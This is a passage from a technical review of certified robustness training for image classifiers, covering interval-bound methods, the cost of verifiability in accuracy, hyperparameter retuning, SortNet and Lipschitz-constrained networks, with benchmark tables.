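This is adversarial training at t = 0 and pure interval training at t = 1. The best values of t were 0.01 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 0.05 for Tiny ImageNet and 0.5 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Even t = 0.01 can matter, because the interval loss can be far larger than the attack loss. If the interval loss is 100 and the attack loss is 1, the two terms contribute about equally.

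SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP give up the guarantee that comes with a low interval loss, since their losses can be lower than the true worst case. A complete verifier has to supply the proofs after training. The CIFAR-10 results of Mao and colleagues show how much these methods depend on it (all figures in %):

| Method | Natural, 2/255 | Certified by intervals alone, 2/255 | Certified by complete verifier, 2/255 | Natural, 8/255 | Certified by complete verifier, 8/255 |
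|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only (IBP) | 67.49 | 54.22 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 49.92 | 57.11 | 48.25 | 32.59 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 12.12 | 63.61 | 52.71 | 35.34 |
| TAPS | 74.44 | 28.22 | 61.27 | 49.96 | 35.25 |
| STAPS | 77.05 | 0.72 | 64.21 | 51.49 | 35.11 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 0.62 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 |

At a perturbation radius of 2/255, interval bounds certify almost nothing for the MTL-IBP network, but branch and bound proves robustness for nearly two thirds of the images. The network has few unstable ReLUs to split on, between 1.53% (a lower bound from sampling) and 3.42% (an upper bound from intervals) of its neurons. Giving the interval-bound loss less weight in training raised natural accuracy by 11 points and certified accuracy by 8.

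At 8/255, the same change raised natural accuracy by almost 6 points and did not change certified accuracy. In the last column, CROWN-IBP is lower than the other five methods, but the differences among those five are too small to rank them. Over three random seeds, their averages lay between 34.9% and 35.3%, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.6 points.

### Why loose bounds can train better

A tighter bound often works worse as a training loss, even though it is closer to the true worst case. Mao and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to the loss becoming less smooth, having sudden jumps, and being highly sensitive to small changes in the weights.

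The lines that bound an unstable ReLU can produce such a jump. CROWN commonly uses y = x as the lower line if the upper limit u is further from zero than the lower limit l, and y = 0 otherwise. If l is −1 and u rises from 0.99 to 1.01, the guaranteed minimum of the ReLU's output falls from 0 to −1. The gradient just before the switch does not reflect this change. Interval arithmetic gives a minimum of 0 in both cases.

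Another explanation is that the network adapts to the loose bound during training. Its weights have to change until the bound becomes tight, and a network with tight intervals is easy for any verifier to check. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite evidence that interval training raises propagation tightness while training with other relaxations does not. The speed of interval training also helped, because Gowal and colleagues used the time saved to train larger networks and try more settings.

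Loose bounds do not always have the advantage at small radii. With tuned settings, CROWN-IBP beat pure interval training by about one point of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and by two on Tiny ImageNet, but lost by almost three on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues did worse than an earlier method with tighter bounds on only one benchmark, which was also CIFAR-10 at 2/255. CROWN-IBP only partly tests the effect of tighter bounds, because it still uses intervals in the hidden layers. Even so, the advantage of loose bounds seems well supported only at large radii.

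### Robustness cost and verifiability cost on CNN7

Mao and colleagues trained the same seven-layer network, CNN7, with every method and tuned each one separately. This makes it possible to split the lost accuracy into a robustness cost (standard to PGD) and a verifiability cost (PGD to MTL-IBP). The accuracies below are in percent and the costs in percentage points:

| Dataset and radius | Standard, natural | PGD, natural | MTL-IBP, natural | MTL-IBP, certified | Robustness cost | Verifiability cost |
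|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50 | 99.47 | 99.18 | 98.37 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50 | 99.43 | 98.74 | 93.90 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27 | 88.67 | 78.82 | 64.41 | 2.60 | 9.85 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27 | 78.71 | 54.28 | 35.41 | 12.56 | 24.43 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96 | 46.78 | 35.97 | 27.73 | 1.18 | 10.81 |

The verifiability cost makes up most of the total in every row, from about two thirds on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 to about nine tenths on MNIST and Tiny ImageNet. Random variation between seeds explains little of this cost on the harder datasets, because the standard deviation of MTL-IBP's natural accuracy across seeds was at most half a point.

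Tiny ImageNet does not have the smallest loss, even though its radius is the smallest. The total loss of 12 points is close to the CIFAR-10 total at 2/255, but it is a quarter of the network's standard accuracy, compared with about a seventh on CIFAR-10. The certified network's empirical robust accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was 28.49%, almost five points below the PGD network's.

The PGD networks' near-zero certified accuracy was measured on only ten images per benchmark, but it does not affect these costs. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) compares the certified accuracy of networks from adversarial and certified training on a larger sample, the first 500 test images of each benchmark.

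The split between robustness cost and verifiability cost at 8/255 depends on which adversarially trained network serves as the reference. Melis and colleagues adversarially trained a CNN7 that reached 73.55% natural accuracy and resisted attacks on 41.99% of images, six points more than the PGD network above. With this network as the reference, the robustness cost rises to 17.7 points and the verifiability cost of MTL-IBP falls to 19.3. The EDAC network of Mao and colleagues is a better reference than either, with 78.95% natural accuracy and 42.48% under attack. It gives a verifiability cost of 24.7 points, which supports the table's figure.

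The drop in accuracy also depends on the certified training method. Melis and colleagues used their adversarially trained network as a teacher for a certified one with the same architecture. Their loss has the form of MTL-IBP, but its first term trains the student to match, on attacked images, the probabilities that the teacher gives to the clean images. Matching these probabilities, unlike fitting ordinary labels, does not push the margin between classes to grow without limit. The student's natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 9.46 points below the teacher's at 2/255 and 19.86 points below at 8/255. Networks trained with MTL-IBP fell below the same teachers by similar amounts.

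On Tiny ImageNet the gap was 6.72 points, compared with 10.81 for MTL-IBP, and certified accuracy was slightly higher, at 28.19%. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* introduces CC-Dist, which trains the student to copy the teacher's internal features. Melis and colleagues list its published result as 27.88% certified accuracy and 43.78% natural accuracy, only three points below the PGD network. When they trained CC-Dist with their own teacher and settings, natural accuracy was the same but certified accuracy was 23.57%. Much of the accuracy loss on Tiny ImageNet therefore came from the training method rather than from verifiability itself.

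Mao and colleagues also tuned for certified accuracy and treated natural accuracy as secondary, and Kaulen and colleagues later found settings with better trade-offs. The table's figures for accuracy lost to verifiable training are therefore upper estimates for this architecture.

### Where the lost accuracy goes

The accuracy loss may be partly due to the number of neurons that interval training switches off. A standard CNN7 uses 43% of its neurons on a typical MNIST image and 36% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST at radius 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP switched off more neurons than pure interval training and were still more accurate, so sparse activations do not by themselves reduce accuracy. At radius 0.3, both methods kept more neurons active than pure interval training, which had difficulty maintaining natural accuracy. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training kept more neurons active at the larger radius, but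 no certified method did. Mao and colleagues conclude that certified networks still underuse their capacity at large radii.

The tuning results also indicate that on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the interval loss constrains the weights too much and leaves the network too simple for the data. All six certified methods did best there with no ℓ1 penalty on the weights. For pure interval training, even the weakest penalty lowered certified accuracy from 35.28% to 34.36%. By contrast, a small penalty improved certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet, where it reduced overfitting.

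The lost images are largely the same from method to method. Mao and colleagues counted how many of their six certified networks could be proved robust on each CIFAR-10 test image, and compared the counts with those expected if the networks failed independently:

| Radius | No network certified | Expected | All six certified | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 2,350 | 35 | 4,311 | 507 |
| 8/255 | 5,206 | 766 | 2,268 | 18 |

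The verifier is not the cause, since a second complete verifier agreed with the first on all but 15 of the 10,000 images at 2/255 and all but 9 at 8/255. Architecture isn't the main cause either, at least on MNIST. When a five-layer and a seven-layer network were trained with interval bounds at radius 0.3, there were 526 images on which both networks failed, compared with the 48 expected if their failures were independent.

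Mao and colleagues suggest that each image has an intrinsic difficulty. However, all six methods rely on intervals, so a shared weakness of intervals could produce the same pattern. The networks trained with EDAC, an adversarial method that uses no intervals, provide a rough check. They failed under attack on about 2,760 images at 2/255 and 5,750 at 8/255, slightly more than the number that no certified network could handle. If these are mostly the same images, which nobody has shown, they are hard for any robust network of this size. That would not explain the certified networks' lower natural accuracy, because EDAC still classifies most of those images correctly when they are not attacked, while the certified networks get many more of them wrong.

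In return for some of the lost accuracy, certified training may make networks more stable under changes that training never covered. Mao and colleagues tested their MNIST networks on 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and added stripes. Certified training improved on standard training for most local changes, but did much worse when the brightness of the whole image shifted. Adversarial training also failed on brightness, and it did better than certified training on stripes but worse on images reduced to their edges. The CIFAR-10 results were similar.

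These comparisons divide accuracy on corrupted images by natural accuracy, which favors networks with low natural accuracy. Suppose a certified network has a natural accuracy of 54% and keeps 95% of it on corrupted images, while a standard network has 91% and keeps 75%. The certified network has the better ratio but classifies only 51% of the corrupted images correctly, compared with 68% for the standard network. This hardly matters on MNIST, where all the networks have natural accuracy near 99%. On CIFAR-10, a better ratio does not show that certified training recovers the accuracy it loses.

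### Certified losses as a defence against attacks

In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) tuned certified losses for empirical robust accuracy to test whether certified training also makes networks harder to attack. If it did, part of the accuracy loss would be justified even where nobody needs a proof.

Adversarial training with a single gradient step per attack takes much less computation than training with five or ten steps of PGD, but the network can learn to resist only the single-step attack. Its accuracy under PGD then suddenly drops to almost zero, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. Adding a certified loss prevented this on CIFAR-10, even at a radius of 24/255.

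Their main experiments used a residual network with 18 layers, where MTL-IBP works badly because the interval loss can become astronomically large. Suppose the attack loss is 1 and the interval loss is 10^12. With t = 0.00001 the interval term is still ten million and swamps everything else. Once the interval loss has fallen to 1,000, the same t gives 0.01, too little to reduce it further. Exp-IBP avoids this by multiplying powers of the losses instead of adding them:

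loss = (attack loss)^(1 − t) × (interval loss)^t

With t = 0.1, the loss is about 16 in the first case and 2 in the second. When De Palma and colleagues tuned both methods to make the deep network verifiable at 8/255, interval bounds certified almost 20% of images after Exp-IBP training and practically none after MTL-IBP training.

The fairest test of robustness used CNN7 with a long training schedule. The figures are the share of images (in %) that survived AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks:

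| Dataset and radius | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 10 steps | Exp-IBP | Intervals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 37.32 | 40.14 | 38.44 | 29.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 18.19 | 21.13 | 20.72 | 21.72 |
| CIFAR-10, 24/255 | 11.47 | 15.14 | 14.79 | 16.73 |
| CIFAR-100, 24/255 | 5.52 | 6.15 | 3.25 | 3.78 |

At 8/255, the usual radius, training with ten-step PGD gave the most robust network, and pure interval training was almost 11 points behind. At 16/255 the two were about equal, with overlapping error ranges. At 24/255, pure interval training led by 1.6 points, so verifiability did not reduce robustness there. Interval bounds alone certified 16.56% of the images, nearly all those the network still classified correctly under attack. But a classifier that always gives the same answer would have 10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so all these networks are barely useful at that radius.

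De Palma and colleagues also tried ForwAbs, a penalty that takes less compute. It multiplies the input radius by |W| in every layer, ignoring the ReLUs, and adds the resulting width to the attack loss. On CIFAR-10 at 24/255, single-step training alone left 0.23% of images robust, and adding ForwAbs raised this to 14.39%. At 8/255, ForwAbs made almost no difference (37.76% and 37.92%).

On CIFAR-100 at 24/255, networks trained with any of the certified losses they tried were less robust than networks trained with five-step PGD, which they attribute to the larger number of classes. Their results support using certified losses to compensate for weak attacks in training and as an alternative to PGD at very large radii on CIFAR-10. At 2/255 and 8/255, where training for verifiability lowers accuracy by 10 and 24 points respectively, the best adversarially trained CNN7 networks remain more accurate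 and more robust against known attacks.

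## Certified training from 2018 to 2026: progress and tuning

Between 2018 and 2026, certified and natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 each rose by about 11 percentage points. At 8/255, interval training raised certified accuracy by ten points in 2018, and ReLU networks have gained only about four more since. Some of the published progress comes from better settings, because older methods improve considerably when researchers tune them carefully.

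### The results of 2018

*Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) extended provable training from small networks to residual networks, which have shortcuts that carry signals past some layers. The method encloses each unstable ReLU between straight lines and trains on the resulting bounds. Computing these bounds requires summing the absolute effects of all input pixels, with similar sums for the unstable ReLUs. Doing this exactly takes a separate pass for each pixel and each unstable ReLU, so the amount of computation can grow with the square of the network's size.

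To avoid this during training, Wong and colleagues sent a few random vectors through the network, with entries drawn from a standard Cauchy distribution. If two pixels have effects of 3 and −1, and their random entries are c₁ and c₂, then 3c₁ − c₂ follows a Cauchy distribution four times as wide. The median of its absolute value is 4, which is the sum |3| + |−1| used in the bound. An estimate from a few samples is good enough for training, although a proof requires the exact value.

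Their residual networks reached 68.28% natural and 53.89% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 28.67% and 21.78% at 8/255. They also reported 63.6% certified accuracy at 2/255 for a cascade, a series of networks in which each one handles the images that the earlier ones could not certify. This figure is close to the best results of 2026 but not comparable with them, because a proof about one network does not by itself cover the whole cascade. A slightly changed copy of a certified image may fail certification at the first network and pass to a later one that gives it a different label. The cascade also had lower natural accuracy than a single network.

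In the same year, Gowal and colleagues certified 50.02% of images at 2/255 and 32.04% at 8/255 with interval training. *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) reported a higher figure of 35.20%, but at a smaller radius of 0.03 (about 7.65/255) and on only 500 test images. The margin of error is therefore about four points either way, so this result does not show that certified accuracy has stood still since 2018.

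### The published series

The next table gives natural and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a separate network for each radius. It follows one line of research and is not a list of yearly records. Kaulen and colleagues collected the figures for CROWN-IBP, intervals, SABR and MTL-IBP from earlier papers. Melis and colleagues list those for CC-Dist and for SortNet, which uses a different kind of neuron. "Retuned" marks results from the search by Kaulen and colleagues. AD-CERT is the adversarial distillation method of Melis and colleagues.

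| Year | Method | 2/255: natural / certified (%) | 8/255: natural / certified (%) | Proof method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Linear bounds, residual network | 68.28 / 53.89 | 28.67 / 21.78 | incomplete |
| 2020 | CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 46.29 / 33.38 | incomplete |
| 2021 | Intervals, improved training | 66.84 / 52.85 | 48.94 / 34.97 | incomplete |
| 2022 | SortNet | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | half the logit margin |
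| 2023 | SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 52.38 / 35.13 | complete |
| 2024 | MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 53.35 / 35.44 | complete |
| 2025 | MTL-IBP, tuned by Mao and colleagues | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | complete |
| 2026 | SABR, retuned | 81.96 / 64.11 | 54.93 / 34.96 | complete |
| 2026 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | complete |
| 2026 | CC-Dist | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | complete |
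| 2026 | AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | complete |

The change of verifier matters mainly at 2/255. For the 2024 MTL-IBP network, an incomplete verifier proved 51.35% of images robust at that radius, while a complete one proved 63.24%. The network would look worse than the one from 2018 if judged by the incomplete verifier alone. At 8/255 the two figures were 34.64% and 35.44%, so weak verifiers do not explain the plateau at that radius.

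### Searching the whole trade-off

Most researchers before 2026 tuned a method by hand until a single setting compared well with published results. Kaulen and colleagues searched over all the main settings together, including the learning rate, training schedule, loss weights, and the radii used for training and attacks. They looked for a Pareto front for each method instead of one best model.

The search starts with ten random settings. The program then fits two statistical models, one to predict natural accuracy from the settings and one to predict certified accuracy. Next, it tries the setting with the largest expected increase in the area under the Pareto front. Suppose the only network so far has 80% natural and 64% certified accuracy, which covers a rectangle of area 0.80 × 0.64 = 0.512. A network with 82% and 62% would add a strip of 0.02 × 0.62 = 0.0124, so it counts as progress even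 though its certified accuracy is lower.

Each search ran for 100 trials, and Kaulen and colleagues merged the fronts from three searches with different random seeds. They set minimum accuracies to keep the search away from useless extremes. At 2/255, for example, a model needed at least 60% natural and 40% certified accuracy. During the search, fast incomplete verifiers estimated certified accuracy. The complete verifier α,β-CROWN then checked the models on the front, or only one from each group of nearly identical models.

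The low-compute estimates ranked models well at 8/255, with rank correlations to complete verification between 0.84 and 1. For MTL-IBP at 2/255 the correlation was only 0.33, so the search may have missed better models. The MTL-IBP front at that radius is best read as a lower limit on what the method can do.

### What retuning changed

Mao and colleagues had already tuned the same methods on CNN7 and used complete verifiers, so their results are the best starting point for measuring the effect of the new search. The arrows run from their figures to one point on each retuned front:

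| Benchmark and method | Natural (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, intervals only | 67.49 → 69.18 | 55.99 → 55.99 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, CROWN-IBP | 67.60 → 76.33 | 57.11 → 60.94 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, SABR | 77.86 → 81.96 | 63.61 → 64.11 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, MTL-IBP | 78.82 → 79.87 | 64.41 → 64.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, intervals only | 48.51 → 50.98 | 35.28 → 35.35 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, CROWN-IBP | 48.25 → 52.47 | 32.59 → 34.41 |
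| CIFAR-10, 8/255, SABR | 52.71 → 54.93 | 35.34 → 34.96 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, MTL-IBP | 54.28 → 54.18 | 35.41 → 35.27 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255, SABR | 30.58 → 42.10 | 20.96 → 27.42 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255, MTL-IBP | 35.97 → 39.75 | 27.73 → 30.67 |

At 2/255, CROWN-IBP gained the most from retuning. In Mao and colleagues' results, it trailed MTL-IBP by 11.2 points in natural accuracy and 7.3 points in certified accuracy. Retuning narrowed these gaps to 3.5 and 3.6 points. Mao and colleagues had tuned for certified accuracy alone, which explains some of the change in natural accuracy but not the rise in certified accuracy.

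The main reason seems to be how much weight the loss gives to ordinary images. Mao and colleagues had trained CROWN-IBP on the certified loss alone, but in the retuned model the ordinary loss still had about 63% of the weight at the end of training. SABR and MTL-IBP also reduce the influence of interval bounds, and the search moved them further in that direction. The small box in SABR shrank from 0.1 to about 0.01 times the training radius on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and the interval weight in MTL-IBP fell from 0.05 to 0.001 on Tiny ImageNet. These two retuned models also trained at about 1.5 and 1.3 times the test radius, respectively.

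Pure interval training could not catch up this way at 2/255. Its highest certified accuracy was 55.99%, more than eight points below MTL-IBP's, so the newer methods are a real improvement at small radii.

The CROWN-IBP results also suggest how much of the progress since 2020 could be due to tuning. At 2/255, AD-CERT is 7.7 points above CROWN-IBP's 2020 result in natural accuracy and 11.1 points above it in certified accuracy. Retuned CROWN-IBP recovers 4.8 and 7.0 of those points, or about 63% of each. Some of that recovery may not come from tuning, because the 2020 result used a different architecture, an incomplete verifier, and none of the later improvements to initialization and batch normalization.

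As a control, Kaulen and colleagues trained CROWN-IBP in their own code with settings published in 2021 and obtained 67.26% natural accuracy. An incomplete verifier certified 53.97% of the images, and attacks succeeded on enough of the others to show that certified accuracy could not exceed 57.82%. The retuned model's 60.94% is therefore 3.1 to 7.0 points higher than the old settings would have scored with a complete verifier. The comparison with Mao and colleagues gives 3.8 points. Tuning alone thus accounts for roughly a third of the apparent gain in certified accuracy since 2020, and the rest probably comes from the other changes.

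At 8/255, retuning could recover little certified accuracy. Retuned interval training reached 52.59% natural and 35.09% certified accuracy at another point on its trade-off front, within about one point of AD-CERT on both measures. Interval training and CROWN-IBP gave the best trade-offs for high natural accuracy, with one interval-trained model reaching 62.20% natural and 28.33% certified accuracy. CROWN-IBP did best at this radius when training ended with almost pure interval bounds, whereas at 2/255 it benefited from keeping the tighter bounds.

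MNIST at radius 0.3 shows a similar plateau. Retuned interval training certified 94.00% of the images there, and AD-CERT certified 93.98%.

### Tuning on the test images

Nearly all these figures are somewhat too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose settings by their results on the test set. Choosing the best of 300 models on the same 10,000 images favours models that happen to suit those images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable, then measured the effect by repeating the CIFAR-10 searches with 20% of the training images held back for tuning. The fronts tuned on the test set were strictly better for every method at 2/255 and better almost everywhere at 8/255.

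They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. The direction of the bias is clear, but some of the difference may come from training on 40,000 images instead of 50,000. They held back the other 10,000 and do not mention retraining the chosen models on the full set.

Random variation between training runs adds to the problem. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the models on their 2/255 fronts with three random seeds, some no longer belonged on the front. The standard deviation between seeds was up to half a point, so they treat only larger differences as significant. By that standard, most differences in certified accuracy among the best 2026 results at 2/255 are too small to rank the methods.

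Tuning on the test set probably distorts comparisons between methods less than it distorts the absolute figures, because most published results share the bias. But a search with more trials is more likely to find a model that scores well on the test set by chance, so part of the improvement from retuning may come from the larger search itself.

### Adversarial distillation

In AD-CERT, a network learns from an adversarially trained teacher while an interval loss keeps it verifiable. AD-CERT's certified accuracy of 65.08% at 2/255 is the highest in the series, but a retuned MTL-IBP model with almost the same natural accuracy (79.10%) reached 64.61%. On Tiny ImageNet, AD-CERT's certified accuracy of 28.19% was the highest among the methods Melis and colleagues compared. They did not include the retuned results, in which MTL-IBP reached 30.67% with about the same natural accuracy.

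At 8/255, AD-CERT averaged 35.78% certified accuracy over three seeds, compared with 35.05% for MTL-IBP. The 0.73-point difference is smaller than MTL-IBP's standard deviation of 0.90 points. AD-CERT varied by only 0.15 points, so it may at least give more consistent results.

Part of the benefit remains when the teacher comes from standard training instead of robust training. Certified accuracy at 8/255 was 34.80% for a similar method with no teacher, 35.37% with a standard teacher and 35.85% with a robust one. About half of the one-point gain therefore seems to come from learning a teacher's probabilities instead of hard labels, although differences this small could be partly chance.

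Comparisons with CC-Dist, which copies a teacher's internal features, also depend strongly on the training setup. Its published certified accuracy at 2/255 is half a point below AD-CERT's. When Melis and colleagues trained it with their own teacher and the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT, it reached 59.80%, more than five points below AD-CERT. They note that the most important settings matched those in the original work and identify the teacher as the main remaining difference.

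### SortNet at 8/255

The best certified result at 8/255 comes from SortNet, which Zhang, Jiang and colleagues introduced in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022). SortNet does not use interval training. It has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so changing each input value by at most ε changes each logit by at most ε. The highest logit can fall by ε while the runner-up rises by ε, so the predicted label cannot change as long as ε is less than half the gap between them. For example, a gap of 0.08 guarantees robustness for any ε below 0.04, which includes 8/255 (about 0.031). The proof takes one ordinary run of the network.

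Ordinary layers satisfy this limit only if the absolute values of each neuron's weights add up to at most 1, which makes some simple functions hard to represent robustly. Suppose a classifier has to detect whether any of ten binary inputs is 1. A neuron that averages the inputs gives 0 if none is 1 and 0.1 if exactly one is. The largest possible gap between the logits is then 0.1, so the guaranteed radius is only 0.05. A neuron that takes the maximum gives 0 and 1 in the same two cases, which allows a radius of 0.5.

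Zhang and colleagues proved that adding more ordinary layers cannot solve this problem. For any non-constant function of d binary inputs that depends only on how many of them are 1, there is a dataset on which no network of ordinary layers can achieve a radius larger than 1/(2d). With ten inputs, this limit is 0.05, as in the example.

A SortNet neuron avoids the limit by sorting its inputs and taking a weighted sum, with weights that shrink by a constant factor, such as 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Because sorting is slow, training uses a random estimate with the correct average. If training drops each input with probability 0.5, the largest remaining input is the original largest half of the time and the second largest a quarter of the time, which matches the weights.

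At 8/255, SortNet certified 40.39% of CIFAR-10 images, 4.6 points more than AD-CERT, and its natural accuracy was about one point higher. Mao and colleagues' PGD-trained CNN7 classified 35.93% of images correctly under attack, though the best adversarially trained CNN7 networks reach about 42.5%. Certified accuracy on this benchmark can therefore exceed the plateau near 35%, which may come from interval training on ReLU networks. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that found that, on some simple datasets, interval bounds cannot certify enough robustness for any standard ReLU network.

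SortNet is much weaker at small radii. At 2/255, it trails AD-CERT by 11.5 points in natural accuracy and 8.1 points in certified accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, it certifies 18.18% of images, against 28.19%. This is probably because its Lipschitz limit applies everywhere and at every radius, whereas interval-based methods can relax their constraints when the radius is small.

### The verifiability cost at small and large radii

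The next table shows how the newer results change the verifiability cost, again measured from the natural accuracy of Mao and colleagues' PGD-trained CNN7.

| Benchmark | Model | Certified (%) | Verifiability cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP, 2025 | 64.41 | 9.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR, retuned | 64.11 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 64.60 | 7.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, 2025 | 27.73 | 10.8 |
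| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | SABR, retuned | 27.42 | 4.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 27.88 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP, 2025 | 35.41 | 24.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 35.52 | 23.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 40.39 | 23.9 |

At small radii, the accuracy gap between certified and PGD-trained networks has clearly narrowed. The 2018 network at 2/255 was 20 points below the same PGD reference, though it had a different architecture. The best recent models are about seven points below that reference, and their certified accuracy is ten points higher than the 2018 network's. On Tiny ImageNet, better training has cut the gap by more than half since 2025 with almost no change in certified accuracy. The true gap may be slightly larger than these figures, because the PGD networks were not tuned with a 300-trial search on the test set.

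At a radius of 8/255, the accuracy cost fell from 50 points for the 2018 network to about 30 for interval training in 2021, and has fallen by only six more points since. SortNet's certified accuracy is about five points higher than that of the interval-trained networks, but its natural accuracy is almost the same. No model in the series combines certified accuracy above 35% with natural accuracy above 56%.

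## Lipschitz-constrained networks

SortNet can certify an image in one ordinary run because its outputs cannot change faster than its inputs. Most networks with such a Lipschitz limit define it using the Euclidean, or l2, norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. This approach has scaled to full-size ImageNet photographs. As of early 2026, the best such network classifies 57.0% of them correctly and certifies 41.2% at a small radius, while ordinary networks classify 83% to 91% correctly.

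### From margin to radius

Suppose a network has Lipschitz constant 1, so that changing the image by a distance ε moves its list of logits by a distance of at most ε. For one image, the logits are 1.3, 0.8 and 0.1, which leaves a margin of 0.5 between the top two. The shortest movement that closes this margin lowers the first logit by 0.25 and raises the second by 0.25, so that both equal 1.05. Its length is √(0.25² + 0.25²), or about 0.354. No change to the image shorter than that can alter the label. For a network with Lipschitz constant L, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the general rule:

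certified radius = margin / (L · √2)

Researchers usually test at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.141, 0.282 and 0.424. The example image passes at the first two and fails at the third.

A large margin does not guarantee robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant L is known. On one CIFAR-10 image, Brau and colleagues measured a margin of 10.2 for an ordinary ResNet-56, yet an input change of length 0.07 was enough to reduce it to zero. On the same image, a 1-Lipschitz network had a margin of only 0.34, but this certified a radius of about 0.24.

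Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, but multiplying the constants of its layers gives an upper bound. For ten layers with constant 2, the bound is 1,024, so a margin of 10 certifies a radius of only 0.007. If every layer has constant 1, the product stays at 1 however deep the network is.

### Layers that cannot amplify

The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. Dividing the weights by this factor sets the constant to 1, but the layer may then shrink vectors in other directions. If each of ten layers halves the same feature, about a thousandth of it remains, and any margin that depends on it shrinks by the same factor. Orthogonal weights avoid this because they only rotate or reflect vectors, but the layer can then no longer amplify a useful feature or suppress a distracting one.

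Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, build orthogonal weights W from unrestricted weights V:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

I is the identity matrix. If V is the column (1, 1), the layer reflects (x₁, x₂) to (−x₂, −x₁). A single layer of this kind cannot represent every orthogonal matrix, such as a quarter turn, but a stack of them can represent more. Lai and colleagues compared seven ways of limiting the layers in nearly the same CIFAR-10 architecture. Natural accuracy ranged only from 85.4% to 87.2%, and certified accuracy at 36/255 from 76.4% to 78.3%.

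The constraint restricts convolutions more. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) proves that a filter on a single channel preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can shift the image but cannot blur it or detect an edge. The paper's network, also called LipNeXt, therefore shifts some channels by one position in each of four directions and mixes the channels with orthogonal weights. Without the shifts, the network's natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

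ReLUs satisfy the Lipschitz limit, but they erase negative values and can shrink the margin. Sorting activations reorder values without erasing any. MaxMin, the most common one, replaces each pair of numbers with the larger followed by the smaller. It turns x and −x into |x| and −|x|, whereas a plain ReLU network under the same limit cannot represent |x| without weakening the signal. However, Brau and colleagues cite a proof that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLUs can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output.

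Residual networks add each block's input x to its output g(x). If g has Lipschitz constant K, the usual upper bound on the sum's constant is 1 + K, which is an overestimate unless the two parts change in the same direction. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) makes g a single convolution without an activation, so the sum is one linear operation whose constant is easy to estimate directly. The network, LiResNet, has its activations between the blocks. Each block is simpler, but the network can be deeper. Its training loss includes the estimated Lipschitz constant, and its weights are not forced to be orthogonal.

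Designers also give up some standard components. Batch normalization tends to loosen the bounds, and ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

### Accuracy lost to the limit and to the margin

Dividing all logits by L turns any network with Lipschitz constant L into a 1-Lipschitz network that assigns the same labels. Limiting the Lipschitz constant therefore does not have to reduce accuracy, although particular constrained layers may reduce it. Accuracy falls mainly when the network is also trained to have large margins.

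*An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) gives the clearest evidence. It trained 1-Lipschitz networks with orthogonal convolutions, once for natural accuracy and once for robustness at 36/255:

| Dataset and training goal | Parameters (millions) | Natural (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 2.3 | 91.5 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, robustness | 41.3 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
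| ImageNet, accuracy | 53.1 | 68.2 | 0 |
| ImageNet, robustness | 53.1 | 42.1 | 26.3 |

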